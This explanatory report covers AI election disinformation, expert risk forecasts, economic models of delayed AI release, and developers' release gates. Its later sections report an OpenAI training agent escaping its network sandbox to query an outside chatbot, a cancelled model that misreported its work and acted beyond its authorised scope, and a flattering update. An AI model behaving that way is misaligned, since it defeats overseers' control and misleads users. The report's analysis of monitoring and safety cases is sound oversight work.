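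Nearly half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, soon after AI tools that produce realistic text, images and audio became widely available. One commentator predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In one large survey, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark* reports that six weeks before the US election, more than half of Americans were very or extremely concerned that AI would be used to mislead people, and says that the alarm rested on very little evidence.

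In one incident, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But Simon and Altay found that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also found that campaigns and their supporters used AI to fake events less than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions.

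The forecasters had reasoned that if AI made false stories cheaper to produce, there would be more of them, and more voters would be misled. Simon and Altay reply that a false story affects an election only if someone sees it, believes it and votes differently because of it. Suppose a fake video reaches 1% of voters, 10% of those viewers believe it, and 2% of the believers change their vote. The video would change 20 votes per million voters. Ten such videos would change at most 200, and probably fewer, because they would compete for the same viewers' attention.

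These percentages are invented, but there is good evidence that political persuasion is difficult. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, and the effect was very small. AI did not remove this difficulty, as messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were, on average, no more persuasive than its untailored ones.

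People who spread falsehoods also had little need for AI, because they could already put a false caption on an old photograph, and their audience mostly wanted a story that suited its views, not a technically convincing fake. Political campaigns didn't make full use of the new tools in 2024 either. A report from a group aligned with the Democrats found that most campaign teams used AI for simple jobs such as drafting emails.

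Simon had doubted the predictions in print in 2023, so he was not a neutral judge of them two years later. But his own sceptical forecast was more accurate than the alarming ones. He and Altay relied on decades of research into persuasion that was available to everyone. Their review is limited to broadly democratic countries, and a small change in votes or a slow loss of trust would be hard to detect.

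The volume of AI-made campaign material eventually rose. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied 12,977 candidates for American office and found a significant increase in detectable AI content between 2023 and 2025. It did not measure whether the content influenced anyone. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced political ads by 4 September 2026, with total spending of just under $80 million. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) put the total at over $187 million by the last weekend before November's midterms, compared with about $50,000 in 2024.

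Strategists and analysts told NPR that AI-generated political ads did not sway voters (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, republished by NHPR, 2026). More than 90% of the spending on them supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Those losses are weak evidence about the ads' effect, because the same candidates might have lost by more without them. CNA quotes experts who warn that some covert interference may have gone undetected. Still, spending on AI ads rose more than 3,000-fold in two years, and nobody has shown that it changed a result. Anyone who had predicted the influence of AI content from its volume would have been badly wrong.

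### What 272 experts expect

The mistake over the 2024 elections is a reason to be cautious about expert forecasts of other harms. In a 2026 MIT study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated how severe 24 kinds of AI risk could become by 2030. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'.

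On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results if governments and companies continued their existing practices. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would help, but they still put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment.

These figures are the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies, because there is no record of past cases to count. "Catastrophic" covers very different outcomes, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. A few very high answers can also pull up an average.

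The answers are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the figure implied by the answers is lower, but it is unclear how much lower. The study is a useful guide to what specialists think deserves attention. They ranked false information among the five most severe risks, and the recent elections are a reason to ask what evidence supports that ranking.

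### What to forecast and what to monitor

Forecasts are most reliable when the new effect resembles something people have already measured. A developer that knows how often a chatbot fails with each kind of user, and roughly how many users of each kind it will have, can estimate the number of failures. Decades of experiments made it possible to predict that AI-written political ads would have small effects. Simulations can show some of what a group of agents will do if the simulated agents and setting resemble those of the real release.

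It is hard to forecast how people will adapt to a system unlike any they have used, or where a social threshold lies. Interactions between companies' systems are also hard to predict, because no developer can test its system against rivals' unreleased ones. In these cases, forecasters can often identify a danger but not how large it will be or when it will occur, so someone has to monitor what happens.

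Großmann recommends continuously monitoring AI's effects on society instead of relying on one-time certification. This is consistent with his argument that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm, because that argument is about software that inspects what an AI system reads, writes or does. People who monitor social effects can count outcomes, such as unread objections at a planning office, without having to judge each thing the system wrote.

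Outcomes also have causes other than the AI system, as the dispute over young workers' jobs shows. Monitoring works best when someone has recorded conditions before the release and can compare later outcomes with those in a place the system has not reached, as researchers did when Italy blocked ChatGPT. Monitoring also has to leave time to act. The futures exchange could interrupt the flash crash because its automatic pause was already in place.

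## When waiting pays if release cannot be undone

A developer has a reason to delay releasing an AI system if it can neither predict the system's effects on society nor take the system back. But people go without the benefits in the meantime, and waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to learn about the harms. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s. They disagree about how it applies to AI, mainly because they disagree about whether people can learn about AI's harms without using it.

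### The option value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that could not be restored once developed. Leaving such land undeveloped has an extra value, now usually called option value, because people can decide later, when they know more.

Suppose a company wants to mine a valley. The mine would earn $10 million in its first decade. In the second decade it would either earn $50 million or, if the valley contains valuable medicinal plants, cost society $40 million. The two outcomes are equally likely, and biologists will know which one to expect by the end of the first decade.

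Mining now is worth $15 million, which is the first $10 million plus an average of $5 million from the second decade. Waiting is worth $25 million on average, because whoever waits can read the biologists' report and mine only if the news is good, which gives a 50% chance of $50 million and a 50% chance of nothing. Someone who ignored the report would value waiting at only the $5 million average and start digging now. The option value is the $20 million difference between the $25 million from deciding after the report and the $5 million from deciding now on averages.

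The option to wait is valuable only if the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and useful information arrives in time. If the company could cheaply restore the valley, it could start mining and stop when the report came. If the biologists would learn nothing, the company would only lose the first decade's income by waiting. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the value of this option is mathematically the same as the value to an investor of being able to postpone an investment.

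Decision-makers also have to weigh option value against the benefits of acting now. If the mine earned $30 million in its first decade, mining now would be worth $35 million and waiting would still be worth $25 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions were always wrong.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. They ask how quickly a planner who cares about everyone should let it spread. Their model has four parts:

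1. **Sectors.** The economy has many sectors, such as banking and education, and each uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster.
2. **A possible disaster.** The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage each year, and the damage grows as the technology becomes more powerful.
3. **Learning.** Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come. Each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.
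4. **Getting stuck.** When a disaster comes, some sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever come is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Out of 100 such economies, 20 would be headed for disaster. After 20 years, disaster will have struck about 13 of them. Among the 87 that have had no disaster, about 7 still have one coming, so the chance has fallen to about 8%.

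The planner switches a sector to the new technology when the extra output this year is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck:

α*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [*Q*<sub>O</sub> / (ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − α)*Q*<sub>N</sub> / (ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

*Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> are the quality of the old and new technologies, *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. μ is the chance that a disaster is still coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that a sector gets stuck. The damage in the sector is δ times the new technology's quality. ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future benefits and harms.

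The left side is the extra output. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and the sector gets stuck. The term in brackets is what the sector then loses, which is all its future output from the old technology plus the amount by which yearly damage exceeds the new technology's output.

Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, *g*<sub>O</sub> at 2%, η at 50% and α at 1. The two technologies start equally good, and δ ranges evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors. In one version, the new technology grows by 3.8% a year. By year 20 it is 43% better than the old one, so a sector that switches gains 0.43 units for every unit it used to produce. The chance of a disaster that traps the sector is 8.4% × 5% × 50%, or about 0.21% a year.

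A trapped sector loses its old output for good. That output starts at 1 a year and grows by 2% a year, so at a 4% discount rate it is worth 1 / (0.04 − 0.02), or 50. For a sector with a δ of 1.2, the net damage adds 143, so the expected yearly loss is about 0.21% of 193, or 0.41. This is slightly less than the gain of 0.43, so the sector should switch. For a sector with a δ of 3, the expected yearly loss is about 3.1, so it should wait.

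Solving the condition for δ gives the threshold *L*. Every sector with damage below *L* should use the new technology:

*L* = α + (ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>) × [(α − *r*) / (μλη) − *r* / (ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>)]

Here *r* is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's. The threshold rises over time because μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one. Since δ is spread evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors, the share of sectors that should have switched is (*L* − 1) / 4. The table gives that share if no disaster has happened yet.

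| Year | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Best share of sectors, 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors, 3.8% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With 3.8% growth, no sector should switch until about year 9, and the last should switch near year 59. With 2.6% growth, the last sector should switch near year 43.

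### Why faster growth can justify waiting longer

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. The first is that a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, so faster growth in the technology also makes the potential damage grow faster. If yearly damage starts at one unit and grows by 2.6% a year, the discounted total is about 71 units. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the total is 500.

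Second, a short delay matters less when the technology grows faster, because more of its value lies in the distant future. The first ten years account for about 2% of the total value if growth is 3.8% a year, compared with about 13% if it is 2.6%.

Both reasons depend heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. In the example, these are 3.8% and 4%, so the planner cares almost as much about the technology's output in a century as about its output today. If the discount rate is 5% and everything else stays the same, the order reverses, and the last sector switches near year 32 with the faster technology and near year 36 with the slower one. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that faster growth slows adoption after some date but allows the opposite before it. "Faster progress calls for slower adoption" is therefore not a general rule.

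The result also requires large damages. If a sector's damage is smaller than what it produces with the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The abstract of the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), left out this condition, but the journal version says that damages must be "large". The journal version also says that the best path "typically" starts slowly and speeds up, a qualification missing from the earlier abstract. It reverses an inequality in the condition for speeding up but keeps the same threshold formula.

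The chance of getting stuck matters about as much as the discount rate. If that chance were 10% instead of 50%, about 34% of sectors should have switched by year 20, rather than 5%, and the last would switch near year 34. Making a technology easier to remove can therefore shorten the wait by decades.

### Why firms adopt too early

Firms make the same calculation but count only the damage they expect to bear themselves. As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that each firm bears the square root of the damage in its sector. Where δ is 4, the firm counts only 2, so with 3.8% growth it switches in about year 37, while the planner would wait until about year 54. By year 20, 12% of sectors have switched, compared with 5% under the planner. By year 40, 97% have switched, compared with 30%.

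A government could tax each sector's use of the technology at a rate equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. In the sector where δ is 4, the tax in year 37 would be about 95% of the firm's output from the new technology, which is close to a ban. By year 54 it would be 41%, and the firm would then switch when the planner wanted it to.

Such taxes require a separate estimate of the damage in every sector. A single tax for all sectors is simpler and slows adoption everywhere, but it cannot change the order in which sectors switch. That is a problem if the most harmful uses do little harm to the firms themselves. AI-made disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt it.

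Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a policy that lets low-damage sectors adopt the technology as they choose and bars the others from using it until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage, and that combining it with a tax is better still. The government needs only a rough idea of which sectors are most dangerous. They compare the policy to the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for uses it classes as high risk, such as operating critical infrastructure.

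According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), taxes have a further weakness if developers are more optimistic than regulators. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million and might do $400 million of damage, and the developer must pay for any damage. A regulator who thinks the chance of damage is 25% expects $100 million of damage and would rather the developer waited. A developer who thinks the chance is 5% expects to pay $20 million, so it releases the system. Regulators could tax optimists more, but developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimists.

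Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator require a trial with a limited number of users when the risk is uncertain, and then either approve the system or have it withdrawn. The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer believes. But the recommendation assumes that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial.

### Joshua Gans's reply

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the technology even when nobody uses it. No sector adopts the 3.8% technology in the first eight years, but the estimated chance of disaster still falls from 20% to about 14% over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread.

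The economist Joshua Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if people learn about AI's harms only from use, releasing it more slowly also slows learning. Society then has a reason to adopt AI faster, to find the harms sooner and respond to them. That reason is stronger if society can reverse the release.

A January 2024 draft of the paper, Gans (2024), sets out a model with two periods. In the first, a planner chooses what share of people get the system. If the system is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the period equals that share, so a release to half of people reveals the harm half the time. In the second period, the planner chooses again.

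Suppose that giving everyone the system for one period produces 1 unit of benefit, and that if the system is harmful it also does 4 units of harm. The chance that it is harmful is 25%, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. The expected harm in the first period is 25% of 4, or 1, which cancels the benefit. Releasing the system therefore has an expected net benefit of zero in the first period, and any gain has to come from what people learn.

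If release is reversible, the planner should release the system to everyone. The system has a 75% chance of being harmless, in which case everyone keeps it and gains another 1. If it is harmful, the planner withdraws it and the second period is worth 0. The total is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675.

If release is irreversible, people who have a harmful system in the first period must keep it in the second, at a net loss of 3 if everyone has it. Releasing it to everyone is worth 0.9 × (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3) = 0. Releasing it to nobody is also worth 0, because the planner learns nothing and faces the same gamble, with an expected value of 0, in the second period.

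Releasing the system to half the population is better than either. The planner has a 12.5% chance of discovering harm, in which case half the people are stuck with a harmful system, at a net loss of 1.5. Otherwise the planner sees no harm, and the chance that the system is harmful falls from 25% to about 14%. Releasing it to everyone is then worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.43. The total is 0.9 × (0.875 × 0.43 − 0.125 × 1.5), or about 0.169.

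| Share of people given the system in the first period | Value if release is reversible | Value if it is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.338 | 0.169 |
| Everyone | 0.675 | 0 |

The best choice also depends on how likely harm is. If release is reversible, the planner should release this system to everyone as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%. If release is irreversible, full release is best only up to about 15%, partial release is best between 15% and about 29%, and no release is best above that. These limits follow from the payoffs, but the draft's formula for the reversible case has a sign error and would put the limit at 61%.

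Irreversibility therefore favors waiting only in some cases. A planner who expects the benefits to be greater than the harm should release less than they otherwise would, in case there is bad news, but a slightly pessimistic planner should release more, because good news could make a wider release worthwhile.

Preparing for the harm can also change which choice is best. If better defences cut the harm from 4 to 2, releasing the system to everyone would have a value of 0.95 and be the best choice, even if nobody could reverse the release. Gans's examples of such defences include spending on cybersecurity and on social security for people who lose their jobs.

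### Tests against learning from use

Gans's model can also show how good a test before release must be to justify waiting. Suppose a laboratory test takes one period, costs nothing and, if the system is harmful, detects the harm half of the time. The planner runs the test before releasing the system to anyone, then releases it to everyone if the test finds no harm. This plan is worth about 0.338, twice as much as the best irreversible release without a test. Even a test that detected the harm only a quarter of the time would do as well as releasing the system to half the population.

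If release is reversible, waiting for the test matches the 0.675 from releasing to everyone only if the test detects the harm every time. So whether to wait for a mediocre test depends mostly on whether release is reversible.

Gans accepts that testing before release works well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a laboratory as outside it. He thinks it works much less well when the harm depends on how people adapt. For example, students who could get essays from a chatbot might lose motivation at first but later learn more from a personal tutor. A short test could detect the loss of motivation but miss the later gain in learning.

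Economists had a very similar debate about land in the 1980s. Replying to a critic of Arrow and Fisher, Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for starting part of an irreversible project is stronger if people can learn about it only by starting. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But Fisher and Hanemann thought most of the important uncertainty was about environmental damage, which scientists could study without drilling. Similarly, biologists can find out whether a forest's plants have medical uses without clearing it.

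Fisher and Hanemann were right to ask this question about each harm separately. Some of AI's harms are like the forest, because they can be studied without anyone being harmed. The US government found through testing that DeepSeek's models complied with requests for phishing messages, and Anthropic had a test for flattery more than two years before OpenAI released its flattering update. The effect of chatbots on the hiring of young workers is more like the oil, because laboratory tests can't reproduce a labour market.

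Gans assumes that a trial with 1% of the population has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. That is too pessimistic for many harms, since 1% of a large country is hundreds of thousands of people. If such a trial had a 50% chance of revealing the harm, it would be worth 0.334 even if those people could never give the system up, which is nearly twice the value of releasing it to half the population. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues allows for this by letting small trials reveal more than their share of the population would suggest.

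For other harms, Gans's assumption is too optimistic. A trial with scattered individuals would miss the harm from Critch and Russell's advice bot, which arose in groups of friends. Gans also assumes that a full release always reveals the harm within one period, but economists took nearly three years to document the decline in young workers' jobs. If a full release had a 50% chance of revealing the harm in time, its value in the reversible case would fall from 0.675 to 0.338, the same as the laboratory test's.

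A trial also preserves the option to stop only if someone can actually stop it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how a single company should adopt AI, treats a pilot as a middle option between deploying and waiting. The pilot has a limited cost, teaches the company how to use the technology and leaves it free to abandon the project. A company that dismissed its experienced staff during the pilot would lose much of that freedom.

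### What the wait costs

The long delays in Acemoglu and Lensman's example greatly reduce output. If no disaster has come by year 20, the economy produces about 29% less than it would if every sector had switched to the 3.8% technology. By year 40, it produces about 36% less. The planner accepts this loss because the technology's later benefits are so large. People who die in year 30 get little from those benefits, and the model does not count them separately from people born afterwards.

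Waiting for a good test can also be worse than releasing the system without it. In Gans's model, if the chance of harm is 10% instead of 25%, releasing the system to everyone at once is worth 1.14, even if nobody can ever reverse it. Waiting for the test that detects harm half of the time is worth only 0.675, because everyone goes without the system for a whole period. The wait would be easier to justify if the test took a few weeks, and many tests of AI models do not take years.

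These figures treat a harm of 4 as four times as bad as a harm of 1. Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar assumption and acknowledge that the results could change if people especially want to avoid very bad outcomes. Both models are therefore poor guides to the risk of human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman also count damage as lost output, and in Gans's model people must survive the first period to learn from it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, describes the case for delay as concerning risks short of extinction.

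Both models also have a single planner who decides for everyone. If a real company waits, a rival may release a similar system in the meantime. The company then loses its lead, and society gets the harm anyway. Likewise, a government that delays a system may not prevent the harm if its citizens can download the system from abroad. Waiting is worth the most to someone who controls whether the release happens at all, such as a developer with a clear lead or a group of governments acting together, and much less to one of 20 companies with similar systems.

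Waiting still has some value. The company can find defects in its own system, and it avoids adding to the harm. Publishing its results may also persuade others to wait.

### Which releases each model fits

Gans's reversible case fits changes to hosted models when users quickly notice the harm. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update within a week. But the company could have tested for flattery beforehand with very little delay, so the update is a poor example of a harm that people could discover only from use.

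Gans's model also leaves out the fact that withdrawing a hosted model stops further harm but does not repair harm already done. If the possible harms include deaths, a release is partly irreversible even when the developer can switch the system off in a minute. The 0.675 for a reversible release would then be too high.

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait fits an open-weight model that might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and the developer can learn a lot beforehand by having experts try to misuse the model. Waiting would prevent little harm if people can already download an equally capable model.

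Changes to work and education fall between the two models. People learn about them mainly from use, as Gans argues, but they learn slowly, and the changes become harder to reverse as companies and schools reorganise around AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a constant chance of getting stuck, and Gans treats release as either reversible or irreversible throughout. If that chance starts low and rises, as Collingridge thought it did with most technologies, it is best to learn from use early and on a small scale, while people still have their old methods. In a commentary, Gans (2024) called for more small experiments and for ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse.

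The hardest case is an open-weight model whose harms would appear only in wide use. Tests would miss them, and nobody could undo the release after finding them. Gans's compromise of releasing the system to half the population would not work, because the developer cannot control how many people copy the files. But the developer could first offer the same model as a hosted service, limit the number of users, watch what happened and switch the model off if necessary. It would publish the weights only if the results were good. This would delay the open version by some months, but the developer would learn from the model's use while it could still withdraw it.

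## How readiness for release is judged

A developer that delays a release to gather evidence has to decide how much is enough. It can decide in advance by setting a release gate, a checkpoint that a system may pass only if specified evidence meets a specified standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026, and OpenAI delayed another at the US government's request, but the rules behind these decisions differ widely.

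### The four parts of a gate

A release gate has four parts:

1. A property the system must have, such as refusing to help anyone build a biological weapon.
2. Evidence that the system has the property, such as the results of 500 attempts by experts to get that help.
3. A threshold the evidence must meet, such as no more than two successful attempts.
4. Someone who decides whether the system passes.

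A release gate may not stop anything if one of its parts is missing. OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update did not measure flattery. They also appear to have had no threshold at which expert testers' unease would block release, so managers could weigh that unease against good metrics afterwards.

The threshold can rarely be zero failures. Nair (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic has warned it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Requiring full robustness would therefore stop every release. A usable threshold has to be a maximum failure rate for a safeguard, or a minimum number of hours an expert should need to break it.

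### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether the risk of the most severe harms is low enough to release a model. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must also do so during development.

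The second requirement became important in 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked outside companies before their release. OpenAI then called the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 18 November, OpenAI published a broader process, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the stages in detail.

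| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | In environments cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out |
| Internal | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning; replays of past coding jobs |
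| External | In products for the public and for organisations | Alignment, misuse filters and investigation of suspicious users | Wider safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

A safety review has to approve both a model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. But 日本時事新聞's account lists the tests without a pass mark for any of them, so readers can't tell which results would have stopped a model.

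The internal stage lets OpenAI learn from use on a small scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that employees tried a model trained to work on long tasks, and that it failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. But employees don't represent every user. Few of them are likely to be teenagers in distress or criminals, and there are too few employees to show what happens when half a generation takes a chatbot's advice.

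OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under this arrangement, OpenAI doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree before it releases a model.

### Safety cases for training

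A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear engineers already write them. To show that an agent in training will not attack another company, a developer might argue that the agent can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it before it did any damage. Each step needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can reject the whole argument by showing that one step fails.

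An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 tested all three of those steps. An agent used a fault in the training environment's network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the work took about two and a half hours, so most of the delay was in the correction. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and it has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

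Eight days after that escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a check much earlier than release. The company would need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had taken a similar step in August, when it held back its largest planned run while smaller ones produced "more evidence of alignment".

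thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the September guidelines. Staff would record their dissents and imagine in advance how the run could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve it. Mowshowitz would give the board and ordinary technical staff a say too, because all three approvers are senior managers. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

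He doubts that the full list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that each new level of capability makes them harder to write. An aircraft maker can learn from thousands of flights by one design, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, and some of the old evidence will no longer apply. The company expects safety cases to slow its releases but increase its confidence in them, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

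### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on honesty and on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. The scope authorization problem was that it would continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

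The property and the evidence are fairly clear in this case. OpenAI wanted an agent that reports its actions truthfully and stays within its instructions, and internal tests showed that this one was worse at this than the version already on sale. The threshold is less clear. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which suggests a rule that a new model should not be worse, but OpenAI has not said how much worse would have been acceptable.

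It is also unclear who made the decision. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and the Journal attributes the decision to "the company". Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership would have made the final decision. But the framework's 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability, and neither of Astra's failures belongs to any of them. The decision fits better with OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.

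This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at a company with close rivals, but weaker evidence that they would stop a release the company badly needed. OpenAI already had a flagship on the market and could reuse the same underlying model for later versions, so it lost an upgrade and some time. Sam Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold the model back. In April 2025, by contrast, users in the trial had liked the flattering model, and OpenAI released it.

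### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its November pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them.

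A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may prevent little harm. But the new condition makes the threshold depend on Anthropic's competitors as well as the model. The same model with the same weak safeguards could be a reason to pause if Anthropic is ahead of them but not if it is level with them.

Other developers have similar clauses. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model already available. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also still protect users better than the other developer does. These conditions make OpenAI's clause harder to abuse, though OpenAI decides whether it has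 met them.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 30 November by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause among several measures that press reports sometimes conflated. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* adds that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse.

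Anthropic postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

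The pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to. A written pledge would still have been useful, because outsiders could have learned from it what evidence would end the pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic said it might extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, but that leaves the company to judge its own progress. Its shares rose about 7% that morning. This is a counterexample to the idea that investors always punish delay, though one day's trading can't show whether they reward caution.

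Amodei also promised a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model for research on the capabilities of its successors. The wait is another step before public release, meant to slow AI self-improvement without human guidance. He wants the law to require everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own trial.

### Gates set by governments and industry

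The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs must identify "systemic" risks, define measurable levels for each, state which levels are acceptable, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable with a margin for error. The company must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test the model.

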